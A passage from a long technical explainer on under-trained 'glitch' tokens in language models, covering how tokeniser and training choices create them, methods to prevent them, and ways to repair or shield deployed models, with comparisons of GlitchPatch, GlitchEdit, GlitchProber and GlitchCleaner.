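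The models also did better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. Some projects there contain spam, and others list banned phrases for content filters. OpenAI may have used text from GitHub, but a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

A critic of the analysis objected that an embedding's length can depend on how often the token occurred, the embedding's starting value, the strength of weight decay and what the model trained on last. Reading a short embedding as a sign that a token was absent from training also assumes that weight decay applied to every row and that the input and output tables are separate. The objection is weak for the short embeddings in gpt-oss, because almost all of them belong to entries that should be absent anyway. It is much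 stronger for the long ones. Training on code and reasoning at the end might explain why " code" and " accordingly" have such long embeddings, but it doesn't explain the gambling slogans. Separating the causes would require training models that differ in only one factor at a time.

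## Building a tokeniser and a training run that avoid the gap

Scanning a finished model finds under-trained tokens only after the expensive main training run is over. Developers can prevent many of these tokens before that run starts, because the tokens come from a few choices about the text, the vocabulary and the merge rules.

### Matching the text

The simplest way to avoid the gap is to build the tokeniser on a random sample of the model's training text, taken after all filtering. Land and Bartolo consider the match between the tokeniser's training text and the model's to be the most important factor apart from vocabulary size, and the comparison of GPT-NeoX with OLMo supports this view.

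The main difficulty is scheduling, because the tokeniser can't be trained until the filters are final. Any later change to the filters or the mix of sources can reopen the gap.

The sample need not be huge. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) built tokenisers for English, program code and 22 Indian languages from samples of different sizes. The average number of tokens per word fell from 2.4 with a 1 GB sample to about 1.8 with 10 GB, and larger samples did not reduce it further. About two-thirds of that fall came from one language, Santali, which went from 13.0 tokens per word to 3.6. A small sample therefore mainly hurts languages with little text.

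Land and Bartolo also recommend cleaning the tokeniser's training text, the model's training text and users' input in the same way. If a developer removes carriage returns only from the model's text, for example, the vocabulary entries that contain them go untrained. Either removing or keeping carriage returns everywhere would prevent this. Keeping them is better for a model that edits files, since it may have to preserve the original line endings.

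A developer can treat a written marker for a control token as the token itself or as ordinary text, but should apply the same choice to the training text and to what users type.

### Limiting the weight of one source

A random sample can still contain a file that repeats one string thousands of times, as StarCoder2's did. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count, but did not test this. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, tested a similar idea on program code. They counted how many repositories (separate software projects) each pair occurs in, and tried two ways of using that number.

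One way is to skip any pair found in too few repositories. This also stops everything that BPE would have built on it, because a longer token can't occur in more repositories than its parts do. The other way is to change the score that decides which pair to merge next:

$$\text{score} = F \times \log R$$

Here *F* is how often the pair occurs and *R* is the number of repositories. As an invented example, one pair occurs 10,000 times in a single repository and another occurs 500 times across 100 repositories. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair. Under the new rule, the first pair scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the second scores about 2,300. A milder version uses log(*R* + 1), which would give the first pair about 6,900 and still rank it above the second.

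The researchers tested the vocabularies on newer GitHub files that the tokenisers had not seen. Each vocabulary had 32,508 learned tokens.

| Rule | Entries used, Java | Entries used, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 19,585 | 17,208 |
| Skip pairs found in fewer than 20 repositories | 20,741 | 17,932 |
| *F* × log *R* | 20,552 | 17,708 |

The gain is modest. At most 6% more entries were used, and the text became about half a percent shorter. Many entries stayed unused under every rule, partly because the test had at most 4,000 files per language. Chizhov and colleagues also trained small models, with 100 million parameters, using the new vocabularies, and report substantially fewer under-trained tokens. Building the tokeniser takes longer because the algorithm has to go through up to 77% more merges, but the result is an ordinary list of merge rules that existing software can run.

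Counting sources doesn't catch every kind of unused token. "FHIR" and "chordie" each came from a single project, so the rule blocks them. Fragments such as "verride" and "urrent" pass because they occur in many projects, inside "override" and "current".

The right unit to count is also less obvious for web text. A limit per document would have reduced the weight of the Chinese news page that repeated a gambling phrase 67 times, but it would do little about a slogan that appears once on each of a million pages. Counting websites might work better, though spammers run many websites.

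### Choosing the size of the vocabulary

A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens, with diminishing returns. When Rana and colleagues went from 180,000 entries to 250,000, the average number of tokens per word fell about 6%, from 1.86 to 1.75. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables and 4,096 numbers per row, those 70,000 extra entries would add about 573 million numbers.

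Entries far down the vocabulary list are rarer, but not necessarily too rare to learn. If frequency is proportional to one divided by rank, entry 250,000 would still occur about 300,000 times per trillion tokens. By this rough estimate, a large vocabulary alone does little harm when the tokeniser's training text matches the model's. The danger is that strings near the end of the list need fewer occurrences to be included, so they are more likely to come from one odd source.

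### Reusing another model's vocabulary

Reusing an existing tokeniser saves the work of building and testing one, but leaves a mismatch between the tokeniser and the new training text. Land and Bartolo found some of the highest counts of under-trained tokens in models that combined a large borrowed vocabulary with their own training data. The counts varied among three models in their survey that build on GPT-4's vocabulary: they confirmed 2,450 under-trained tokens in Qwen1.5 32B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 138 in StableLM2 12B. Qwen and Llama also added tens of thousands of entries of their own, so borrowing explains only part of their totals.

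A developer who continues training someone else's model can replace its vocabulary. Rana and colleagues did this with a small Llama model. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their embeddings, and each new token started with the average embedding of the pieces the old tokeniser would have split it into. The researchers then trained only the embedding tables and the output layer, on 40 billion tokens. The average score stayed at 0.34 in English and changed by only 0.01 in Indian languages (0.58 against 0.57), but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.32 to 0.29.

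### Removing intermediate fragments

Training the tokeniser and the model on the same text doesn't help with intermediate fragments, because later merges absorb them in any text. Several variants of BPE remove these fragments and use their vocabulary slots for more useful tokens.

Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, check both parts of a pair after each merge. They calculate what share of a part's occurrences the merge has used up:

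$$\text{share}(x) = \frac{\text{count of the merged pair}}{\text{count of } x \text{ before the merge}}$$

If the share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the tokeniser drops the part. It drops "entucky" as soon as "Kentucky" has its own token. It keeps "ould" longer, because "ould" is part of several common words, and drops it only when the last of them has its own token.

In the earlier toy text, with " old", " gold" and " goldfan", the rule gives these results for the learned tokens:

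| Part | Merged into | Share used up | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ol | old | 20/20 = 1 | Removed |
| _g | _gold | 15/15 = 1 | Removed |
| old | _gold | 15/20 = 0.75 | Kept |
| _gold | _goldf | 9/15 = 0.6 | Kept |
| _goldf | _goldfa | 9/9 = 1 | Removed |
| _goldfa | _goldfan | 9/9 = 1 | Removed |

The four removed tokens are the only ones with no uses left. A threshold of 0.6 would also remove "old" and "_gold", which still occur in the tokenised text. No threshold removes "_goldfan", so if the developer later drops the pages with that username, its entry will go unused as before.

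*Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a fragment's remaining count with that of the next pair to be merged. If the fragment is now rarer, the method removes it from the vocabulary but still uses it as a step in building longer tokens. When "zona" appears outside "Arizona", the tokeniser builds it and then splits it into "zon" and "a". Such fragments made up about 6% of an ordinary 32,000-token vocabulary.

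After BPE has finished, *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) counts how often each token appears in the fully encoded text and hides the rare ones from the model. It then learns more tokens until enough frequent ones have filled the free places. The developer can change the frequency limit without starting again.

| Method | Text shorter by | Tests on models |
|---|---|---|
| Picky BPE (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues) | 0.2–1.1% | Translation about as good, sometimes slightly better |
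| Scaffold-BPE (Lian and colleagues) | 0.3–0.6% | Higher scores in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Pruned BPE (Shao) | 0.3–0.4% | Headline results cover length only |

Removing fragments saves little. Shao estimates that adding 2,000 entries to an ordinary vocabulary would shorten the text by 1.5% to 3.8%, so the removal is worth roughly a few hundred entries.

The effect on quality is less clear. In the largest models that Lian and colleagues trained, the average over seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 60.0%, and the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 15.6% to 18.9%. These are large gains for replacing 6% of the vocabulary. Longer tokens fit more text into the same number of training tokens, but the researchers ruled that out as the whole explanation by training two smaller models on the same text. But they seem to have trained only one model for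 each size and tokeniser, so some of the difference could be chance.

Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues found that most of the tokens they removed had embeddings with small norms, as under-trained tokens do. They write in their abstract that the method "eliminates under-trained tokens", but their frequency plots still show a tail of rare tokens. They lacked the computing power to test the method on a large language model.

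All three methods need a changed encoder, which is a practical drawback. Software that runs only the ordinary merge rules would produce tokens that the model doesn't have. *LiteToken* (2026) also splits leftover fragments during encoding, but it works with an existing tokeniser, doesn't change the other tokens, and needs no further training of the model.

Simply deleting rare entries is riskier. Deleting "_goldfa" and its merge rule, for example, stops the tokeniser from building "_goldfan". *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids this by deleting only tokens that no other token is built from, but this means it can't remove the fragment "_goldfa" while keeping the useful word "_goldfan". *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) points out that earlier work on trimming by frequency did not check whether the rebuilt tokeniser could still produce the tokens it kept.

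*Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026) builds tokens for Sinhala and Hindi from whole syllables, so no token in those scripts can hold only part of a character. The paper reports "0 glitch tokens", but it tested only how the tokeniser encoded 1.5 million sentences, not how a model behaved. The method also replaces syllables seen fewer than 100 times with an "unknown" marker, which loses a little of the text.

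### Varying the split during training

Another approach keeps the fragments and trains the model on them. BPE-dropout randomly skips some merges during training. If it skips each merge with a probability of 10%, then whenever the tokeniser has reduced " goldfan" to "_goldfa" and "n", there is a 10% chance that it stops there and the model trains on the fragment. After training, the tokeniser applies all the merges as usual.

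Kudo's subword regularisation does the same for Unigram tokenisers. It picks a split *x* at random from the likely ones, with a probability that depends on a setting α:

$$P_{\text{sample}}(x) = \frac{P(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} P(x')^{\alpha}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the username had a probability of 0.4 as one token and 0.00001 as "_goldfa" plus "n". The fragment would appear about once in 40,000 times with α = 1, and about 11% of the time with α = 0.2.

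Both methods should also help a model learn spelling, because it sees the same word split in different ways. However, they make training sequences longer, and the fragments still take up places in the vocabulary. If the tokeniser was built from different data and the longer word is missing from the training text, neither method can help, because there is no " goldfan" to split.

There is little evidence from large models, and Land and Bartolo noted in 2024 that nobody had made direct comparisons on state-of-the-art models. In a translation experiment by Lian and colleagues, BPE-dropout raised the English–German score from 29.31 to 29.50 with ordinary BPE, but only from 29.76 to 29.78 with Scaffold-BPE. Dropout may help less once the fragments are gone, though differences this small could also be noise.

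### Using the last entries for phrases

Rana and colleagues changed the end of the vocabulary, where tokens are rarest. Their tokeniser learns 180,000 tokens in the usual way, then lets merges cross spaces for the last 20,000, which produces tokens such as "in the morning". It still blocks merges across sentences, because the resulting tokens could make the model's output unstable.

They compared it with a tokeniser that had the same first 180,000 entries and continued with ordinary BPE. They trained a model of about a billion parameters with each tokeniser, took the tokens whose embeddings were closest to those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training, and counted how many came from the last 20,000 entries. The tokeniser with phrases had far fewer of these tokens.

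This is weaker evidence than it sounds. They looked at no more than the 400 closest tokens and did not test whether the models could repeat them. The list also has a fixed length, so if fewer of its tokens come from the end of the vocabulary, more must come from the rest. The comparison therefore shows that common phrases are better trained than rare word pieces, but not that the total number of under-trained tokens fell.

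Letting merges cross word boundaries can also produce unwanted tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an ordinary tokeniser can already merge whole phrases, which is how gambling slogans became tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Phrases learned this way need the same protection against repetitive sources as single words.

### Checks before the main run

Encoding and decoding every entry, as described earlier, finds unreachable tokens in minutes without running a model. It is especially useful after someone has added tokens by hand or changed the pre-tokenisation.

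The next check is to count every token in the final training text. A developer has to tokenise that text anyway, so counting adds little work:

```python
from collections import Counter

uses, documents = Counter(), Counter()
for ids in tokenised_documents:   # one list of token IDs per document
    uses.update(ids)
    documents.update(set(ids))

for i in range(len(tok)):
    if uses[i] < 1000 or documents[i] < 100:
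        print(i, repr(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(i)), uses[i], documents[i])
```

The limits of 1,000 uses and 100 documents are only starting points. The document count matters because a token can occur often and still come from one file.

Counting tokens in a sample of the training data is a poor substitute for counting them in all of it. If a token occurs 300 times, each in a different document, a random 1% of the documents has about a 5% chance of missing it. If all 300 occurrences are in one document, the chance is 99%.

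A small training run can then reveal problems that the counts miss. Land and Bartolo recommend scanning the embeddings after such a run, or testing on a different body of text, which can expose errors in how the developer prepared the main training text. For their experiments on code, Chizhov and colleagues trained each small model on 15.7 billion tokens using two graphics processors. They also added three placeholder tokens as the reference set for the scan.

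Land and Bartolo think that exempting absent tokens from weight decay during training could make under-trained tokens less harmful, but they know of no systematic tests of this in recent large models.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes directly has no learned vocabulary, so no username can get an entry of its own. It needs at most 256 entries plus a few control tokens.

The drawback of byte models is that their sequences are longer. Lian and colleagues measured about 3.9 bytes per token on the Pile with ordinary BPE, so a byte model has to process almost four times as many positions. Because attention compares pairs of positions, the number of comparisons grows about fifteenfold. The increase is larger for scripts that use three bytes per character. Rana and colleagues' tokeniser fits about 11 bytes of Hindi into each token, compared with 5.4 bytes of English.

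Newer designs group bytes inside the model to recover the lost speed, so that its largest layers run once per group. The Byte Latent Transformer, from researchers at Meta, starts a new group where a small helper model is highly uncertain about the next byte. H-Net learns where to place the boundaries as it trains the rest of the model. Both avoid a fixed list of tokens, though a model can still handle a rare string badly if its training data contained few similar strings.

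In 2024, Land and Bartolo wrote that developers had not widely adopted byte models. BPE was still common in August 2026, when Shao named Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral's models as examples. One of the leading closed systems could still be a byte model, since their developers don't always say how they process text.

### Why developers still ship unused tokens

Developers leave some tokens unused on purpose, as placeholders, so that they or their users can later add control tokens without changing the tokeniser. Jamba's vocabulary of 65,536 entries includes 1,542 untrained special tokens. Such placeholders do no harm as long as ordinary input can't produce them.

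Others are mistakes. Google released a fix for Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported that its tokeniser was splitting HTML tags that had their own entries, so Google probably hadn't run the check itself.

For the rest, the reasons are mostly guesswork. One possible reason is that developers choose the tokeniser early, before the training text is final, because every later change means encoding the text again and repeating the test runs. Another is that removing fragments brings too little benefit to justify maintaining a non-standard encoder in every program that runs the model. The benefit is indeed small, since removing fragments shortens text by well under 1% in most of the experiments above, but these measurements don't show that any developer weighed it against the extra work.

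## Repairing or shielding a model already in use

Once a model has been trained, its operator can no longer prevent under-trained tokens, and retraining it to fix a few hundred of them would rarely be worth the cost. The remaining options depend on access to the model. A customer of a hosted model can change only the text of a prompt. Someone who runs the model can also change the token IDs that the tokeniser passes to the model, or alter the model itself.

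### Filtering or rewriting the text

The simplest shield is a program that tokenises each prompt, checks the token IDs against a list of under-trained tokens, and blocks or changes the prompt if it finds a match. It should compare IDs rather than strings, and it needs the complete prompt, including any template, because the characters around a string can change how the string is split into tokens.

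The list should be short. Including every token that fails one of Tang and colleagues' three tests would also block many prompts that the model can probably handle. Listing only severely under-trained tokens would block far fewer of them.

Rewriting a troublesome string is often better than blocking it. A program can replace a username with "User_1" before sending the prompt and put the real name back into the answer. This works for summarising a discussion or sorting a table, but not for questions about the name itself. Adding a space or hyphen, as in "fort awesome", keeps the name recognisable but changes the text, so it is unsuitable for passwords or function names.

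### Why a model can read a different split

A tokeniser always splits the same text the same way, called the canonical tokenisation, but other token sequences can spell that text too. For example, " cat" might be one token, two tokens (a space and "cat") or three (a space, "c" and "at"). If the token for a string is under-trained, an operator can send the model shorter tokens that spell the same string. This helps only if the model handles splits that did not appear in its training data.

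Many models can cope with text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, with the text split this way. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept on average.

| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
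| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some tasks even became easier. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

Models with only pre-training did much worse. Given a prompt split into characters, they wrote words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet when asked to repeat oddly split words and correct any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B recognised the words almost as well as the instruction-tuned version (90.8% against 92.0%). Neither version reliably distinguished an oddly split word from a misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes, but the base model imitates the mistakes while the instruction-tuned one has learned to answer fluently anyway.

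If that explanation is right, a repaired model might treat a username as a misspelt word and "correct" it. The repetition test can't rule this out, because it used ordinary words and told the model to correct typos.

The results for English are also too optimistic for other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random splits lowered the average score by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The loss for Llama is about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model, though the tasks differ. Scores fell most in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces.

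Ghosh and Jyothi left nine more languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, so there are few other splits to try. They also found that a little extra training on text with varied splits makes models more robust. Even when that text is only in English, the models become more robust in other languages too.

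Both studies changed how the whole question was split into tokens. A repair changes only one token in the prompt, so it should do much less harm.

### Deleting merge rules

An obvious way to change how a string is split into tokens is to delete the merge rule that creates the faulty token. Tang and colleagues tried this in *GlitchPatch*, deleting the last merge of every token that failed a repetition, spelling or counting test.

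| Model | Failing tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Failing share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 17.2% before, 18.9% after |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40.7% (about 12,000) | 6.5% (about 14,200) | 11.9% before, 12.7% after |

The deletions broke more tokens than they fixed. For example, "rastructure" fails the tests, but it is also an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", which passes. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails on that word too.

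Undoing more merges didn't solve the problem. Going back two steps instead of one raised the share of fixed tokens for Qwen but lowered it for Llama, and going back three steps did the opposite. The number of broken tokens grew with every step in both models.

### Replacing only the faulty token

GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone. It lets the tokeniser finish, then replaces the ID of each faulty token with the IDs of smaller pieces that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" keeps its own ID, so the model still receives it as one token. For GPT-2's tokeniser, the replacement could look like this, with `tok` as in the earlier examples:

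```python
pieces = ["ĠSolid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik", "arp"]   # Ġ is a leading space
rules = {43453: tok.convert_tokens_to_ids(pieces)}

for old, new in rules.items():
    assert tok.decode(new) == tok.decode([old])   # must spell the same text

ids = tok.encode(prompt)
patched = [j for i in ids for j in rules.get(i, [i])]
```

The model then receives `patched` instead of `ids`. Choosing the pieces is the difficult part. BPE almost certainly made " SolidGoldMagikarp" by joining " Solid" to "GoldMagikarp", so undoing the last merge would give the model another odd token.

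In the toy vocabulary from earlier, nine splits of " goldfan" avoid its own entry. If the model fails on the fragments "ol", "_g", "_goldf" and "_goldfa", only three splits remain, and the shortest is "_gold", "f", "a", "n". Real vocabularies often offer many more, so GlitchPatch narrows them down in stages:

1. List the splits made only of tokens that pass all three tests, with at most eight extra tokens.
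2. Estimate how reliable each split is from how often its pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail some short prompts. Keep the best eight.
3. Drop any split that fails one of three check prompts, and score the rest on twelve other prompts.
4. Take the split with the highest score, and save it only if the score is above 0.05 and the split passes four further prompts.

The score in the third stage is

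$$U = \frac{\text{fixed}}{12} - 2\times\frac{\text{broken}}{m_+} - 0.02\times\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here *m*₊ is the number of the twelve prompts that the model passes with the original token, "fixed" is the number that change from fail to pass, "broken" is the number that change from pass to fail, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passes four prompts with the original token. A split that fixes six of the others, breaks one and adds three tokens scores 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.0075 = −0.0075. A split that fixes five, breaks none and adds one token scores higher, at about 0.41, even though it fixes fewer prompts.

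If the original token fails all twelve prompts, *m*₊ in the formula is zero and the program can't calculate a score, so it leaves the token unrepaired. The worst tokens are the most likely to be skipped for this reason. On Qwen3.8 27B, this affected only about 0.1% of failing tokens, perhaps because some of the prompts are yes-or-no questions that a model can pass by guessing.

Testing the splits makes a large difference. Over ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.1% of failing tokens (range 80.5% to 91.0%). On three of the models, Tang and colleagues also tried splitting every failing token into single characters or bytes, which fixed 48% to 54%, and only 32% to 36% under the limit of eight extra tokens. Two tokens can each work well and still fail side by side, as with the pairs of partial characters described earlier. For Qwen3.8 27B, ignoring how well neighbouring pieces work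 together lowered GlitchPatch's rate from 87.5% to 81.7%.

Looking up the IDs and processing the extra tokens slowed the average request by less than 0.1% when one request in ten contained a listed token. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. These times probably leave out the search for the failing tokens, because all the methods in the comparison started from the same list.

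### Correcting activations

The other repairs change the model's calculations. GlitchProber, described earlier as a way to find failing tokens, is also meant to repair them by adjusting activations in selected layers. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, first run a sample of normal tokens through the model and look for neurons (the units that compute the activations) that are active for more than 99% of the tokens, and for neurons that are active for none.

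When a listed token appears in a prompt, the program pushes both groups towards their normal behaviour:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + \beta \quad\text{(normally active)} \qquad a_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\alpha} \quad\text{(normally silent)}$$

With β = 1.5 and α = 4, for example, the activation of a normally active neuron rises from 0.2 to 1.7, and that of a normally silent one falls from 6 to 1.5. These fixed settings repaired 36.8% of failing tokens on average across five models. Calculating the settings from each model's activations raised the average to 50.1%.

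The correction can restore the general pattern of a normal token, but it can't supply the information about spelling that an under-trained token's embedding lacks. The correction probably works best on tokens that the model has learned but handles badly.

It can also damage other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. Another group later found that Yi 6B's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 40.7% to 11.2%.

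### Editing embeddings

GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues' earlier paper *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes the faulty row of the embedding table and needs no training. It mixes the token's embedding with those of up to ten normal tokens nearby. If α is the neighbours' share and *n̄* their average, the new embedding is

$$e' = (1-\alpha)\,e + \alpha\,\bar{n}$$

The program tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps an edit only if the model's behaviour improves. The edit is permanent, so it adds no delay when the model runs.

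This makes the vector more like those the model usually processes, but the neighbours have different spellings. For a severely under-trained token, they may not even be related in meaning. With tied embeddings, the edit also changes the output embedding, which affects how likely the model is to write the token in other texts.

### Adding a small adapter

Repairing a model by training it on correct answers can damage its other abilities, because the training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of repetition, its MMLU score fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four options.

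Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition that is switched off for most prompts. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{s}{r}\,AB$$

The rank *r*, here 4, is the width of the narrow matrices, and *s* is a scaling factor. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed token and 0 otherwise. In Llama 2 7B, each of the large matrices has 4,096 × 11,008 numbers, or about 45 million, while *A* and *B* together have about 60,000. Adapters for two matrices in each of ten layers add about 1.2 million numbers, or 0.02% of the model.

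The calculation is the same as in the original model when λ is 0, but when λ is 1 the adapter acts on the whole prompt, including the ordinary words. A slightly different model therefore processes the whole of a long document even if it contains only one listed token.

Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired, on average across five models, 86.9% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat. However, they trained the adapter on the same tokens, with the same prompt wording, that they had used to find the failures. The result mostly shows how well the adapter learned its training answers, and is weaker evidence of how a model would handle the tokens in a new sentence. Average benchmark scores hardly changed, and text generation was about 5% slower.

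### How much the comparison proves

Tang and colleagues ran all four repairs on the same ten models. They also drew 2,000 failing tokens from each of five of these models, whether or not any method had repaired them. They used these tokens in three practical tasks: copying a sentence, answering a question about something whose name contains the token, and completing a function that uses the token as an identifier.

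| Repair | Failing tokens fixed | Sentences copied exactly | Questions answered | Functions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 41.3% | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 47.0% | 51.4% | 57.3% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 61.3% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 65.7% | 69.3% | 68.3% |

GlitchPatch chooses its splits using prompts for repetition, spelling and counting, the same skills that the first column measures, so the practical tasks are better evidence for it. The gains on those tasks show that the splits help beyond the prompts used to choose them. But the model still makes a mistake in about a third of the sentences it copies. Tang and colleagues give no figure for similar sentences without failing tokens, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes the tokens cause.

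The team that built GlitchPatch produced this ranking, and several of its members also built GlitchEdit. The two outside methods did much worse here than in their developers' own evaluations. GlitchProber fell from 50.1% to 24.6% and GlitchCleaner from 86.9% to 70.7%. Different models and tests can explain part of this, but GlitchCleaner also fell from 95.1% to 68.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested. Fan and colleagues counted only repetition failures, using their training prompt. When Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures, GlitchCleaner's average was still 68.3%, so the definition of a failure doesn't account for the gap, but the prompts might. Until another group repeats the comparison, the order of the methods is more believable than the exact differences between their scores. Repeating it is difficult for now because *GlitchPatch* is a preprint from October 2026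 and its code is not yet public.

Tang and colleagues also report that GlitchPatch broke none of the normal tokens. This follows from the design rather than from an experiment, because normal tokens are not in the table and the model receives the same input for them as before. The claim doesn't cover listed tokens that already work well in ordinary text. A common word piece that fails only the counting test gets a new split everywhere, including in sentences where the model already handled it correctly.

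The harm from this seems small. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 489 items contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. Five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

On Qwen3.8 27B, 5.0% of the failing tokens could not be split any other way. Most of these were single bytes or other short units. Another 7.5% had at least one other possible split but stayed unfixed, usually because no split scored high enough. Of the tokens with more than 50 possible splits, 98.7% were fixed, compared with 85.4% of those with one to three.

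None of these figures measures how well the repairs work on severely under-trained tokens, which are a small minority of the tokens tested. GlitchPatch might work well on them, because it bypasses the bad input embedding and gives the model pieces it can copy one by one. GlitchEdit and GlitchProber start from the bad embedding and try to improve on it.

The replacement doesn't change the output embedding, however, so the model may still be unable to write the faulty token and have to build the name from smaller tokens. The reader sees the same text either way.

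Tang and colleagues also found that failing tokens can weaken a model's safeguards against harmful requests, and that repairing the tokens reduces this risk.

### Choosing a repair

Customers who use a model through an API can usually send only text, so their only options are filtering and rewriting. The safest way to keep names, codes and identifiers exact is for the customer's own program to send the model a placeholder and insert the real string afterwards. If the model has to receive the string, the program should compare the model's copy with the original, byte for byte, and try again with different spacing or punctuation if they differ. A string that works today is worth testing again later, because the provider may change the model without notice.

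Replacing token IDs is the best repair to try first for someone who hosts a model with open weights. It leaves the weights unchanged, barely slows the model, and is easy to reverse by deleting a line from the replacement table. The host can start with the severely under-trained tokens from an embedding scan, rather than listing tens of thousands, and add any others that cause trouble in real prompts. The host can then choose the splits by testing them on the tasks the model performs. The table applies to only one version of the model, so it has to be rebuilt after any fine-tuning. A model without instruction tuning needs extra care, since it may imitate the unusual split. If the serving software accepts only text, editing the embedding is a reasonable substitute, provided the host checks the model's other abilities afterwards.

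The developer can do all of this and also correct the cause in the next tokeniser and training run. For the current model, the developer could ship a tested replacement table with the tokeniser so that each host doesn't have to build one. If the developer plans another round of training anyway, adding text split into tokens in varied ways should make the replacements work better, especially in languages other than English. It also makes sense to add ordinary sentences that contain the faulty tokens, mixed with enough other text to protect the model's general abilities. Of these options, only training on such sentences could teach the model to both read and write the tokens themselves.
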